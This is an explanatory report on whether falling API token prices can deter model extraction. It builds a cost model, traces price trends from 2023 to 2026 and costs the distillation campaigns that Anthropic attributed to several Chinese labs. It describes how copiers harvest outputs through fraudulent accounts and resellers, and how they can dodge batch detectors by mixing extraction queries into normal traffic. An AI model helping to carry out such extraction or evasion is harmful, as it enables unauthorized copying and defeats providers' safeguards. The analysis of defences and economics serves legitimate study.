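# Falling inference prices and the economic deterrence of model extraction

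## How a price is supposed to deter copying

Model extraction is the copying of an AI model's capabilities through the same interface that paying customers use, without the permission of the company that runs the model (the provider). The copier sends the model questions and trains its own model on the answers, without ever seeing the original's internal parameters. Because the provider charges for every answer, it could deter copying without having to detect it, by setting the price high enough that a copy costs more to make than it is worth. Whether this can work depends on how many answers a copier needs, what it actually pays for them and what else it could do with the money.

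### How providers sell tokens

Software sends requests to a provider's model and receives answers through an API, and the provider bills by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of API use on two large marketplaces, lists four things that providers meter: the tokens a customer sends, the tokens the model writes back, any tokens it produces while reasoning, and stored input that the customer reuses across requests. Output costs more than input because a model reads a prompt in a single pass but writes its answer one token at a time. Across the models in the study's data, the median output price is three times the input price.

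For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page currently lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its Fable model. An exchange (one request and its response) with 2,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens costs about 18 cents.

Copiers are heavy users, and heavy users often pay less than the list price. Anthropic charges a small fraction of its normal rate for stored input, and this discount combines with another for requests sent in batches. Such discounts are ordinary. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, explains that a profit-seeking seller will typically charge heavy users more in total but may charge them less per token.

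A copier can keep the text a model produces and train on it repeatedly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of AI pricing, describes the token as a good that nobody can store or resell, since the computation is over once the answer arrives, but this description fits only the computation and not the text.

### When distillation becomes extraction

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a legal commentary, describes how the term has broadened. It used to mean training a small "student" model on the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigned to each possible output. Now it also covers training on a strong model's written answers and using the strong model to grade a weaker one's attempts. Much of this is routine. Anthropic notes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that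 AI companies distill their own large models into cheaper ones for sale. In the same post, it accused three Chinese laboratories of harvesting more than 16 million exchanges.

Distillation becomes model extraction when the provider has not agreed to it. The technique is the same in both cases, which makes them hard to separate in law. A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, counts unauthorized querying as an attack if it gets around access controls, uses fraudulent credentials or breaks terms of service that forbid training on the outputs. Under the bill, courts and officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and timing or from coordination between accounts, and training that the owner allows is exempt. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, supports the bill but objects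 that its definition is too broad because it relies so heavily on terms of service. Sokhansanj argues that distillation is not theft, because a distiller receives only the kind of output any customer could get; the clearer offence, if there is one, is using false identities and evading bans. The dispute matters less for the economics, because a copier pays for its tokens whether or not the law treats the copying as theft.

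### Where the idea came from

Research on model extraction has considered the price of queries from the start. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined cloud services that let the owner of a small predictive model charge others for using it. Google's minimum was then $0.50 per 1,000 queries. One popular kind of model, logistic regression, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability. If the service reports that probability, each answer gives the copier one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with 100 inputs has 101 unknowns, counting a constant, so it can be copied with 101 well-chosen queries. Across the paper's test models, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's platform. That cost did not depend on the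 size of the data set used to train the model. The paper pointed out that a business that recovers its training costs through query charges is in trouble if a customer can copy the model for less than they would have paid in those charges.

Language models are much larger, and nobody recovers them by solving equations, but researchers still found them cheap to imitate. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) estimated the cost, at commercial prices, of attacking models built on BERT, an early language model from Google. It reported that a copy trained only on nonsensical questions kept 95% of the original's accuracy at answering questions about a passage.

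*Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) argued that the literature had exaggerated how cheap extraction is, since attacks that start with no relevant data can need 20 million queries. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues surveyed attacks on image classifiers. They reported that, against the same small benchmark, a copier with suitable images needs under 10,000 queries, while one who has to generate the images needs 20 million. At Google's 2016 minimum price, the first attack would cost under $5 and the second $10,000, neither of which would stop a company.

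### The cost model

A copier's total cost, C, has a part that does not depend on the provider's prices and a part that does:

C = F + d·Q·(t_in·p_in + t_out·p_out) / y

The table defines the symbols and gives each an invented value for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| F | Fixed costs, such as setting up accounts and training the copy | $440,000 |
| Q | Usable exchanges the copier needs | 1,000,000 |
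| t_in, t_out | Input and output tokens per exchange | 2,000 and 4,000 |
| p_in, p_out | List prices of input and output | $5 and $20 per million tokens |
| d | Fraction of the list price the copier actually pays | 0.5 |
| y | Yield: the share of collected outputs fit for training | 0.75 |
| V | What the capability is worth to the copier | $20 million |
| A | Cost of getting the capability the next best way | $5 million |

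The bracketed term is the list price of one exchange. Dividing it by the yield, y, accounts for exchanges that the copier buys but doesn't keep. At a yield of three quarters, a copier must buy four exchanges to keep three. The price deters copying only if the cost of copying, C, exceeds the smaller of V and A. V is what the capability is worth to the copier, and A is the cost of getting it another way, such as developing it independently or starting from a model that anyone may download.

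Suppose now that the provider multiplies its list prices by some factor m and nothing else changes. Write T for the copier's present token bill, the whole second term of the formula. The new cost is F + m·T, and it reaches the bar when

m = (min(V, A) − F) / T

The break-even multiplier is the ratio of the price at which copying stops being profitable to the current price. If it is below 1, existing prices are enough to deter copying. If it is negative, copying would lose money even if the model's answers were free.

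In the example, an exchange costs 9 cents at list price, 1 cent for the input and 8 for the output. The copier buys 1.33 million exchanges to keep a million. These would cost $120,000 at list price, but the copier pays half, so T is $60,000. C is $500,000, a tenth of the $5 million it would cost to get the capability another way. The break-even multiplier is ($5,000,000 − $440,000) / $60,000, or 76. To stop this copier by price alone, the provider would have to charge $380 per million input tokens and $1,520 per million output tokens.

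The multiplier is inversely proportional to the token bill. Halving list prices doubles it to 152, and if the copier pays a tenth of the list price instead of half, it rises to 380. A defence that ruined nine tenths of the usable answers would help the provider by lowering it to 7.6. A cheaper alternative also lowers the multiplier, to about 9 with A at $1 million. But that helps the provider little, because the copier is then close to getting the capability without copying.

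Two of the quantities the formula treats as fixed can change with the price. One is A, the cost of the next best way to get the capability. For a customer who only wants to stop paying for queries, the alternative to copying is to keep paying, so raising the price also raises A. If the answers this customer would otherwise buy cost more than the answers needed to make a copy, each price increase makes copying save more. The model owners in Tramèr's study faced this kind of customer, so charging more would have strengthened the incentive to copy.

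*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Q. Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) analyses a copier who sells the copy to the provider's own customers and chooses how many tokens to buy, with more tokens giving a better copy at a diminishing rate. It proves that, when customers are spread evenly in how much they care about quality, raising the provider's price increases copying below a threshold price and reduces it above. Below the threshold, the extra revenue from a slightly better copy grows with the square of the provider's price, while the cost of the tokens grows only in proportion to it. Above the threshold, the copier buys fewer tokens because even a mediocre copy can win customers by being cheap. In one numerical case the threshold is about 0.23, on a scale where a price of 1 would leave the provider with no customers. The result comes from a stylized market with two firms and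 a single token price, and the paper constructs a different mix of customers for which the pattern does not hold. It is still a good reason to treat the break-even multiplier as a low estimate when the copier is a competitor.

### Raising the price for everyone, or only for copiers

A uniform price rise affects every customer, so it can deter copying only if the break-even multiplier is lower than the increase that would drive ordinary customers away. For the invented copier, ordinary customers would have to tolerate a 76-fold price rise.

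It is uncertain how large a price rise customers would accept. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a company serving a model raises its price by 1%, the tokens it sells fall by about 1.1%. Applied mechanically, that means a seller that doubled its price would lose a little over half its volume, and one that raised it 76 times would keep less than 1%. These extrapolations are unreliable because the estimate comes from short-run price differences between companies hosting the same downloadable model. Customers there can switch to an identical product, and the marketplace's automatic routing did some of the switching. Demand across the whole market is less sensitive to price. Customers also already pay large premiums. Demirer and colleagues find that closed models sell for roughly eight to ten times the price of open ones with similar test scores and still take most of the traffic. A provider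 with a clearly better model could probably raise its prices severalfold and keep many of its customers, but this is much less likely if it raised them dozens of times over.

A uniform price rise would also drive away hobbyists long before it deterred a well-funded copier. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter, found that businesses with critical tasks will pay high prices, while hobbyists and developers' automated pipelines move to cheaper models.

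When the break-even multiplier is higher than ordinary customers will tolerate, the provider has to make copiers alone pay more, which it can do without changing the list price. Dziedzic and colleagues propose making users solve computational puzzles that get harder as their queries reveal more about the model. *Caliber* (2026) adds noise to the numerical scores that some APIs return, so a copier who wants clean scores must repeat each query and average the results. This lowers the yield in the formula. The noise offers less protection to a chatbot, because copiers can train directly on its written answers.

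A penalty is another cost of this kind. Sen and colleagues show that if the chance of detection rises suitably with the number of tokens bought, then at any provider price some finite fine, together with expulsion from the market, stops copying altogether. That fine can be very large. In the case they work out explicitly, deterring the purchase of even the first token requires a fine of at least the market's size times the provider's price, divided by the chance of catching the copier at that token. If that chance is one in a million, the fine must be at least a million times the market's value at that price.

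A provider must identify copiers before it can charge them more, and it can seldom do so from a single query. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) therefore compares batches of 1,500 queries with a provider's normal traffic. The detector caught every batch made up entirely of extraction queries and wrongly flagged 0.3% of batches that contained none. When extraction queries made up only 5% of each batch, it caught 59% of the batches. A copier who can mix extraction queries with other customers' traffic may thus pay only the ordinary price.

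## What happened to token prices between 2023 and 2026

That ordinary price has fallen much further since 2023 for a fixed level of capability than for the best model available. Answers as good as those of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in March 2023, now cost a tiny fraction of what they did then, while a buyer who always wants the best model pays roughly half as much per token as in 2023. The price a copier faces therefore depends on whether it wants an old capability or the newest one.

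### The price of a fixed capability

The usual way to measure the fall in token prices is to pick a test score and track, month by month, the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, did this for the investment firm a16z using MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In November 2021, only GPT-3 could score 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download) matched that score for $0.06 per million tokens. The price of a score of 83, which required a GPT-4-class model, fell 62-fold in about 20 months.

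Epoch AI, a research group, extended the method to six tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and chat. It used the scores of record-setting models as thresholds, identified each later model that met a threshold at a new low price, and fitted an exponential curve to those prices. Each price was an average of the model's input and output prices, weighted three to one toward input. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

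The highest of these rates are based on a few models over a few months. For example, the price of matching GPT-4o on a set of mathematics problems fell from $7.50 to $0.12 between May and December 2024. Most of that drop came in July, when OpenAI released GPT-4o mini at $0.26. A curve fitted to four such points implies a fall of several hundredfold a year, but the actual fall over those seven months was about 60-fold. Epoch AI is unsure whether the fastest declines will persist.

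*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running a whole test rather than the price of a single token. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the price per token at the time, from April 2024 to October 2025. The cost of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. On the science questions, it fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. On a test of software repair, there was too little data to be sure that the cost fell at all.

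Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch AI's: they count the extra tokens that recent models use, they leave out the market's first years, and they have many more models per test. The first reason applies mainly to reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI excluded these models and found that, for the rest, the cost of a whole test fell nearly as fast as the price per token; where the two rates differed most, they were 200-fold and 400-fold a year. A copier also pays for reasoning tokens, so 5- to 10-fold a year is the better guide to what it would save.

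The number of tokens needed for a given result can also fall. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about Epoch AI's data, compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of a set of university-level mathematics problems. o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that token prices fell 600-fold, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, or about 4-fold a year. The fall was steeper at fixed quality, because Gemini 2.0 Flash is far better than GPT-3. The paper estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. It finds no clear trend for flagship models, where an exponential curve explains only 3% of the variation.

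These half-lives imply annual price cuts of 47% and 36%, far smaller than the other studies found. One reason is that the paper defines its tiers by price, with economy models costing under $0.50 per million input tokens and flagships over $5. When a capability becomes cheap enough, it moves to a lower tier, and the higher tier's trend leaves out that price drop. The paper also sorts models inconsistently, since GPT-4 at $30 appears both as a flagship and as the start of the mid-range trend. The half-lives are therefore weak evidence of how fast the price of any particular capability fell. The result for flagships is more believable, because the providers' own price lists show much the same.

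### The price of the newest models

The price of the best model has fallen, risen and fallen again. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. GPT-4 Turbo followed in late 2023 at $10 and $30, according to *Prices Tumble*, from the same outlet. By May 2024, GPT-4o had lowered the input price to $5. OpenAI then introduced its first reasoning model, o1, at $15 and $60. Appenzeller noted that o1's output price was the same as GPT-3's price at launch.

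Anthropic's prices followed a similar course. YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026) records a 67% cut with Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 then cost $5 and $25, and *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30 in the same period. But Anthropic also opened a tier above Opus, offering the restricted-access Mythos Preview at $25 and $125. In June 2026 it launched Fable 5 at $10 and $50, which it described as less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Fable 5.1 kept that price in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 lowered it by a fifth.

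OpenAI has matched these moves closely. According to Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud vendor, GPT-6 Astra launched on September 3 at $10 and $50, double the previous flagship's list price. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, now has GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, the same as Fable 5.2. Google charges less. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at $4 and $20 from December 1, after a promotion at half that price.

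| Date | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | List price of 2,000 input and 4,000 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | GPT-3 | $60 | $60 | 36 cents |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 | $60 | 30 cents |
| Late 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 | $30 | 14 cents |
| Late 2024 | o1 | $15 | $60 | 27 cents |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $5 | $25 | 11 cents |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | $25 | $125 | 55 cents |
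| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | 22 cents |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 18 cents |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | 18 cents |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $20 | 9 cents |

The price in the last column fell about 40% in the three years and eight months between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2. In Epoch AI's data, the price of matching GPT-4's score on MMLU fell about 200-fold in under two years, from $37.50 to $0.18.

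The two trends differ because one follows the price of a fixed level of capability and the other follows the price of the best available model. For a fixed capability, most of the fall comes from buyers switching to cheaper models that are good enough, not from providers cutting prices on old models. Buyers who want the best model switch to a better one instead. It is often larger and may have no equal for a few months, so its provider can charge a premium. By the time rivals match it and the price of its capability collapses, these buyers have switched to a still better model.

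Frontier models also differ in price. Gemini 4 Carbon costs half as much as Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's own comparison, it scores higher on a test of business workflows (53.9% to 51.4%) and lower on a software engineering test (61.2% to 69.9%). A copier who wants only some of the frontier's abilities can look for a cheaper model that has them.

### What customers actually paid in 2026

List prices don't show what customers pay after discounts, or which models they choose. Several firms publish indices that try to measure both. Ramp, a corporate spending platform, sees its customers' AI bills, and its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price they paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September, or 41%. Part of the fall came from a shift away from frontier models, whose share of tokens dropped from 53% in August to 45%. *The latest ‘crack in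 the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the fall to both this shift to cheaper models and price cuts, such as OpenAI's 80% reduction for its small GPT-5.6 Luna model. OpenAI's customers were paying an average of $0.48 per million tokens, and Anthropic's were paying $0.90.

YipitData, which tracks about 150 trillion tokens a month, found a much smaller decline. In its data, the average price fell 39% in the second half of 2025 but only 6% from January to May 2026, and large companies buying through cloud services were shifting towards expensive models. The difference from Ramp's index is partly due to timing, because YipitData's figures stop in May and much of the fall that Ramp measured came in August.

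The research firm Silicon Data publishes a third index. *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (Slok, 2026) describes it as a measure of total spending that roughly doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, even though the price of a single token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023. *LLM Token Expenditure Index* (Salas) instead describes it as an average price across more than 400 models, weighted by expenditure. If Salas is right, the doubling means that spending moved towards more expensive models, and is weak evidence of how much customers spent in total. The index later fell from about $2.07 in May to $0.97 on August 31, according to Enterprise DNA's *LLM token prices have fallen almost 60% since May*, though those figures give a fall of 53%.

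None of these averages is the price a copier would pay. In Ramp's billing data from earlier in the year, GPT-5.5 cost customers $1.42 per million tokens, less than a third of even its list price for input. The figure is probably that low because most of the tokens were stored input that customers reused, which saves roughly 90% according to YipitData. Ordinary discounts can't easily explain it. A copier that asks many short, varied questions and keeps the long answers has little input to reuse. It can still get the batch discount, which halves GPT-6 Astra's rates according to the cost-management firm CloudZero, but it has no legitimate way to get frontier output for close to a dollar per million tokens.

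### What the two trends do to the cost of copying

The hypothetical copier from the cost model has a token bill of $60,000 and a break-even multiplier of 76. If it can wait a year and buy answers of the same quality from whichever model is then cheapest, its bill falls to between $6,000 and $12,000 at the rates Gundlach and colleagues measured, and the multiplier rises to between 380 and 760. If it wants the newest model instead, and the price drops by a fifth, as it did from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the bill falls to $48,000 and the multiplier rises to only 95.

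The alternative to copying also gets cheaper as a capability ages, partly through open-weight models, and the first calculation leaves this out. If the cost of the alternative fell from $5 million to $500,000, not far above the copier's fixed costs of $440,000, the multiplier would be only 5 to 10. But the provider's price would have little to do with this, since tokens would account for under 3% of the total cost of copying.

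A provider also can't protect an old capability by keeping its own price high, because once several companies sell models with the same score, a copier can collect answers from the cheapest one.

Pricing is therefore most likely to deter extraction of the newest models, whose capabilities are still scarce and whose prices have fallen slowly. Even for these models, the price per token is only part of the cost of extraction.

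### Longer answers and agent sessions

New models use more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the tests stayed flat or rose, even as any given score became cheaper to reach, because people were testing larger models that reasoned for longer. The software-repair test cost thousands of dollars to run on some models. Agents also increase token use because they work through a task in many steps. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents.

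A hypothetical agent session shows how the costs build up. The agent takes 100 steps, and at each one it reads 600 new tokens, writes 400 and rereads everything that came before. By the end it has read 60,000 new tokens, written 40,000 and reread about 5 million. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices, excluding fees for storing text, the new input costs $0.48 and the writing $1.60. The rereading costs only $1.98 because OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens for stored input. The total is $4.06, 23 times the cost of the single exchange in the table.

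The same session would have cost $7.55 on GPT-6 Astra, the previous version. The session's price fell by 46%, more than the 20% drop in headline rates, because OpenAI cut the price of stored input by 60%. So frontier prices are falling faster than the table suggests for a copier who wants to imitate an agent's work.

Whether sessions this expensive would deter copying depends on how many the copier needs. If the hypothetical copier had to replace each of its 1.33 million single exchanges with a session, the sessions would cost $5.4 million at list price. If it paid half that, its break-even multiplier would be about 1.7, and a provider might well be able to raise its prices that much. But if the copier needed only 1.33 million steps, it could get them from 13,333 sessions, which would cost $54,000 at list price. The early extraction studies don't show which count is closer to what a copier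 would need, because they dealt with classifiers and short answers.

### Why prices fell, and whether they will keep falling

Prices fell partly because inference became more efficient. Appenzeller lists better chips, software that needs less computation and memory traffic, arithmetic with fewer bits per number, and smaller models trained on more data. By 2024, a model with 1 billion parameters could outperform one with 175 billion from three years earlier. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* adds the "mixture of experts" design, which runs only part of a model for each token. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used this design in a model that has 671 billion parameters but runs only 37 billion of them for each token.

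Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models to separate efficiency from competition. Any company can host these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. After dividing out the falling price of hardware, they attribute about a 3-fold price drop per year to better algorithms. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* attributes the whole decline to productivity and none to hardware, but it measures productivity as whatever its other factors don't explain, which could include thinner profit margins.

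Competition clearly lowered prices too. The same paper dates a break in the price trend to May 2024, when GPT-4o came out and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million input tokens. The paper overstates the certainty of this break because it applied an ordinary significance test after searching for the date with the strongest break, but the two launches make the date plausible. Early in 2025 DeepSeek offered a reasoning model for $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for o1. The paper concludes that o1's price reflected market power and not cost. Market power probably does explain much of the gap, though this assumes that DeepSeek was covering its costs.

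Price falls that come from efficiency should last, because the techniques remain available, but those that come from subsidy might not. Tunguz, an investor, argued in May 2026 that AI companies cut prices when they have plenty of cash and want market share, and raise them when cash is tight. Google had been raising its prices steeply, and OpenAI's flagship model had become more expensive again. Tunguz inferred the subsidy from the pattern of prices, without data on costs, and Epoch AI had earlier found no clear evidence that shrinking margins explained the falls.

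Since May, prices have mostly fallen or held steady, contrary to Tunguz's view. By August, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. In September, OpenAI halved the price of the two tiers below Astra, and the cuts to Astra and Fable followed. Google is a partial exception. Its price for Gemini 4 Carbon doubled on December 1, and prices for several of its cheaper Flash models will double on January 1, 2027, though each increase only ends a promotion.

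Analysts also disagree about whether the best models will keep their premium. Kharazian thinks tokens are becoming a commodity because mid-range models are now good enough for most work, though he grants that Anthropic probably still has some pricing power. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026) argues instead that the models with the most expensive tokens complete work at the lowest total cost. If Rolfes is right, providers can keep frontier prices high without losing customers, which would also keep model copying expensive.

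How far providers want to cut prices depends on how much more customers buy in response. Slok expects cheaper tokens to raise total spending. Demirer and colleagues see limited scope for this, because their estimate of how customers respond to prices implies that a cut barely raises revenue but gives the provider more tokens to serve. A provider can still gain by cutting prices to take customers from a rival, and Kharazian thinks OpenAI is doing so. A chip shortage would weaken that motive, because a provider without spare capacity can't serve the customers it wins.

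Even if every provider doubled its prices, it would do little to stop the hypothetical copier, since the break-even multiplier would only fall from 76 to 38. A change in what providers charge for could matter more. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens. A copier would then pay for each task based on its value to ordinary customers, even if it took few tokens.

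## The campaigns against Claude in 2026, costed at list price

The copier in these examples is invented, but in 2026 Anthropic published counts of traffic that it attributes to real copiers. Multiplying those counts by list prices gives a rough cost for each campaign. Comparing that cost with what the copying company spends on building models gives some idea of how far prices would have to rise before copying stopped being worth the money.

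### What Anthropic counted

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying the abilities of its Claude models through over 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted coding and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which can produce the reward signal for training a model.

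Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. So MiniMax wanted the newest model, and falling prices have least helped those who copy the newest models.

Anthropic named Alibaba next. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) describes a letter of June 10 to the leaders of the Senate banking committee, in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, from about 25,000 fake accounts. Three months later the numbers were much bigger. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company described distillation by seven Chinese labs and gave totals for five of them:

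- Alibaba made over 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million in a day.
- Moonshot made over 23 million in the same months.
- DeepSeek made over 12.1 million in 14 days of July.
- Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, made over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July.
- Xiaomi made over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April.

The two counts for Alibaba overlap from May 1 to June 5. If the June count was complete, Alibaba must have made at least 122 million exchanges in the next eight weeks, or 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. Either the campaign more than tripled its pace around the time Anthropic complained to the Senate, or the June count missed many exchanges. The first explanation is possible, since the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, but the second seems at least as likely.

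### How far to trust the counts

All these numbers come from Anthropic and cover only the activity it detected. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with that company's published product plans. Outsiders can't check any of this because the underlying records are private. Anthropic also has an interest in these claims, since it supports export controls on advanced chips and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them.

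A September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), also accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of distilling U.S. companies' models. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and believe the Chinese government probably knew of it. The advisory supports Anthropic's account of who was copying, but it contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January 2025, so either the dates or the list must be wrong.

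The counts could understate copying because they leave out traffic that Anthropic missed, everything the labs took from GPT, Gemini and Grok, and the transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude that SenseTime, another of the seven labs, bought from data vendors. They could also be too high because the labs reached Claude through resellers that mix many customers' requests. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes it harder to tell which lab sent each request.

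### What the accused replied

None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment on it, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chen and Zhang (2026) noted in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered a Chinese state newspaper in June either. They instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry.

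In July, after the White House accused Moonshot of distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge and added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). In a note to its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the Georgetown University research centre CSET wrote that the ministry was denying the distillation while also arguing that everyone does it.

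The ministry repeated both points on September 9, in reply to the U.S. agencies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The statement came a day before Anthropic's September report, which Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) dates to September 10, so it doesn't address the new totals. None of these replies disputes the number of exchanges, and they mostly concern whether distillation is wrong.

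### From exchanges to dollars

Anthropic bills by the token but reports the campaigns in exchanges, and it hasn't published how many tokens the copiers used. The blogger zeetwii guessed in *So you want to steal a model?* that each exchange in the February campaigns used 8,000 tokens, the top of a range for ordinary conversations found in a quick web search. The post prices every token at $25 per million, the output price of Claude Opus 4.6. An exchange then costs 20 cents, and 16 million exchanges cost $3.2 million.

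zeetwii thought this was probably an overestimate. In one respect it is, because it charges for the copier's questions as if Claude had written them. Input to Opus 4.6 costs only $5 per million tokens. If 7,000 of the 8,000 tokens were input and 1,000 were output, the exchange costs 3.5 cents for the input and 2.5 cents for the output. At 6 cents each, 16 million exchanges cost $0.96 million, less than a third of the published estimate.

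But 8,000 tokens per exchange may be far too few. The labs wanted to copy Claude's skill as an agent, and agents reread the history of a task at every step. Fortune (2026) describes the February traffic as long, high-token conversations. If each exchange used 50,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, it would cost 25 cents for input and 5 cents for output, and all 16 million exchanges would cost $4.8 million.

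The table applies the three assumptions to each company. Anthropic's figures are minimums, which is why the February rows add up to slightly more than 16 million exchanges.

| Campaign | Exchanges | 8,000 tokens, all at $25 (20 cents) | 7,000 in, 1,000 out (6 cents) | 50,000 in, 2,000 out (30 cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported in February | 150,000 | $30,000 | $9,000 | $45,000 |
| Moonshot, reported in February | 3.4 million | $680,000 | $204,000 | $1.0 million |
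| MiniMax, reported in February | 13 million | $2.6 million | $780,000 | $3.9 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | $30 million | $9 million | $45 million |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | $4.6 million | $1.4 million | $6.9 million |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | $2.4 million | $730,000 | $3.6 million |
| Zhipu, 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | $680,000 | $204,000 | $1.0 million |
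| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | $80,000 | $24,000 | $120,000 |

In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects essay responding to the February accusations, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a separate guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. He didn't price them. They would cost $1.1 million to $3 million if seven in eight were input, as in the 6-cent case, and $3.8 million to $10 million if all were output. For Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, the same guess gives $11 million to $28 million with mostly input and up to $94 million with only output. The $94 million figure is very unlikely, since no agent writes 25,000 tokens at each step without reading anything.

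Discounts on stored input, however, would lower the bill. Suppose 45,000 of the agent's 50,000 input tokens were history that Anthropic had already stored and billed at a tenth of the normal rate. Ignoring the fee for storage, the exchange would then cost about 10 cents instead of 30, and Alibaba's bill would be about $15 million. Anthropic did not say in February which Claude models the three companies had used, and any use of cheaper models would lower the bill further.

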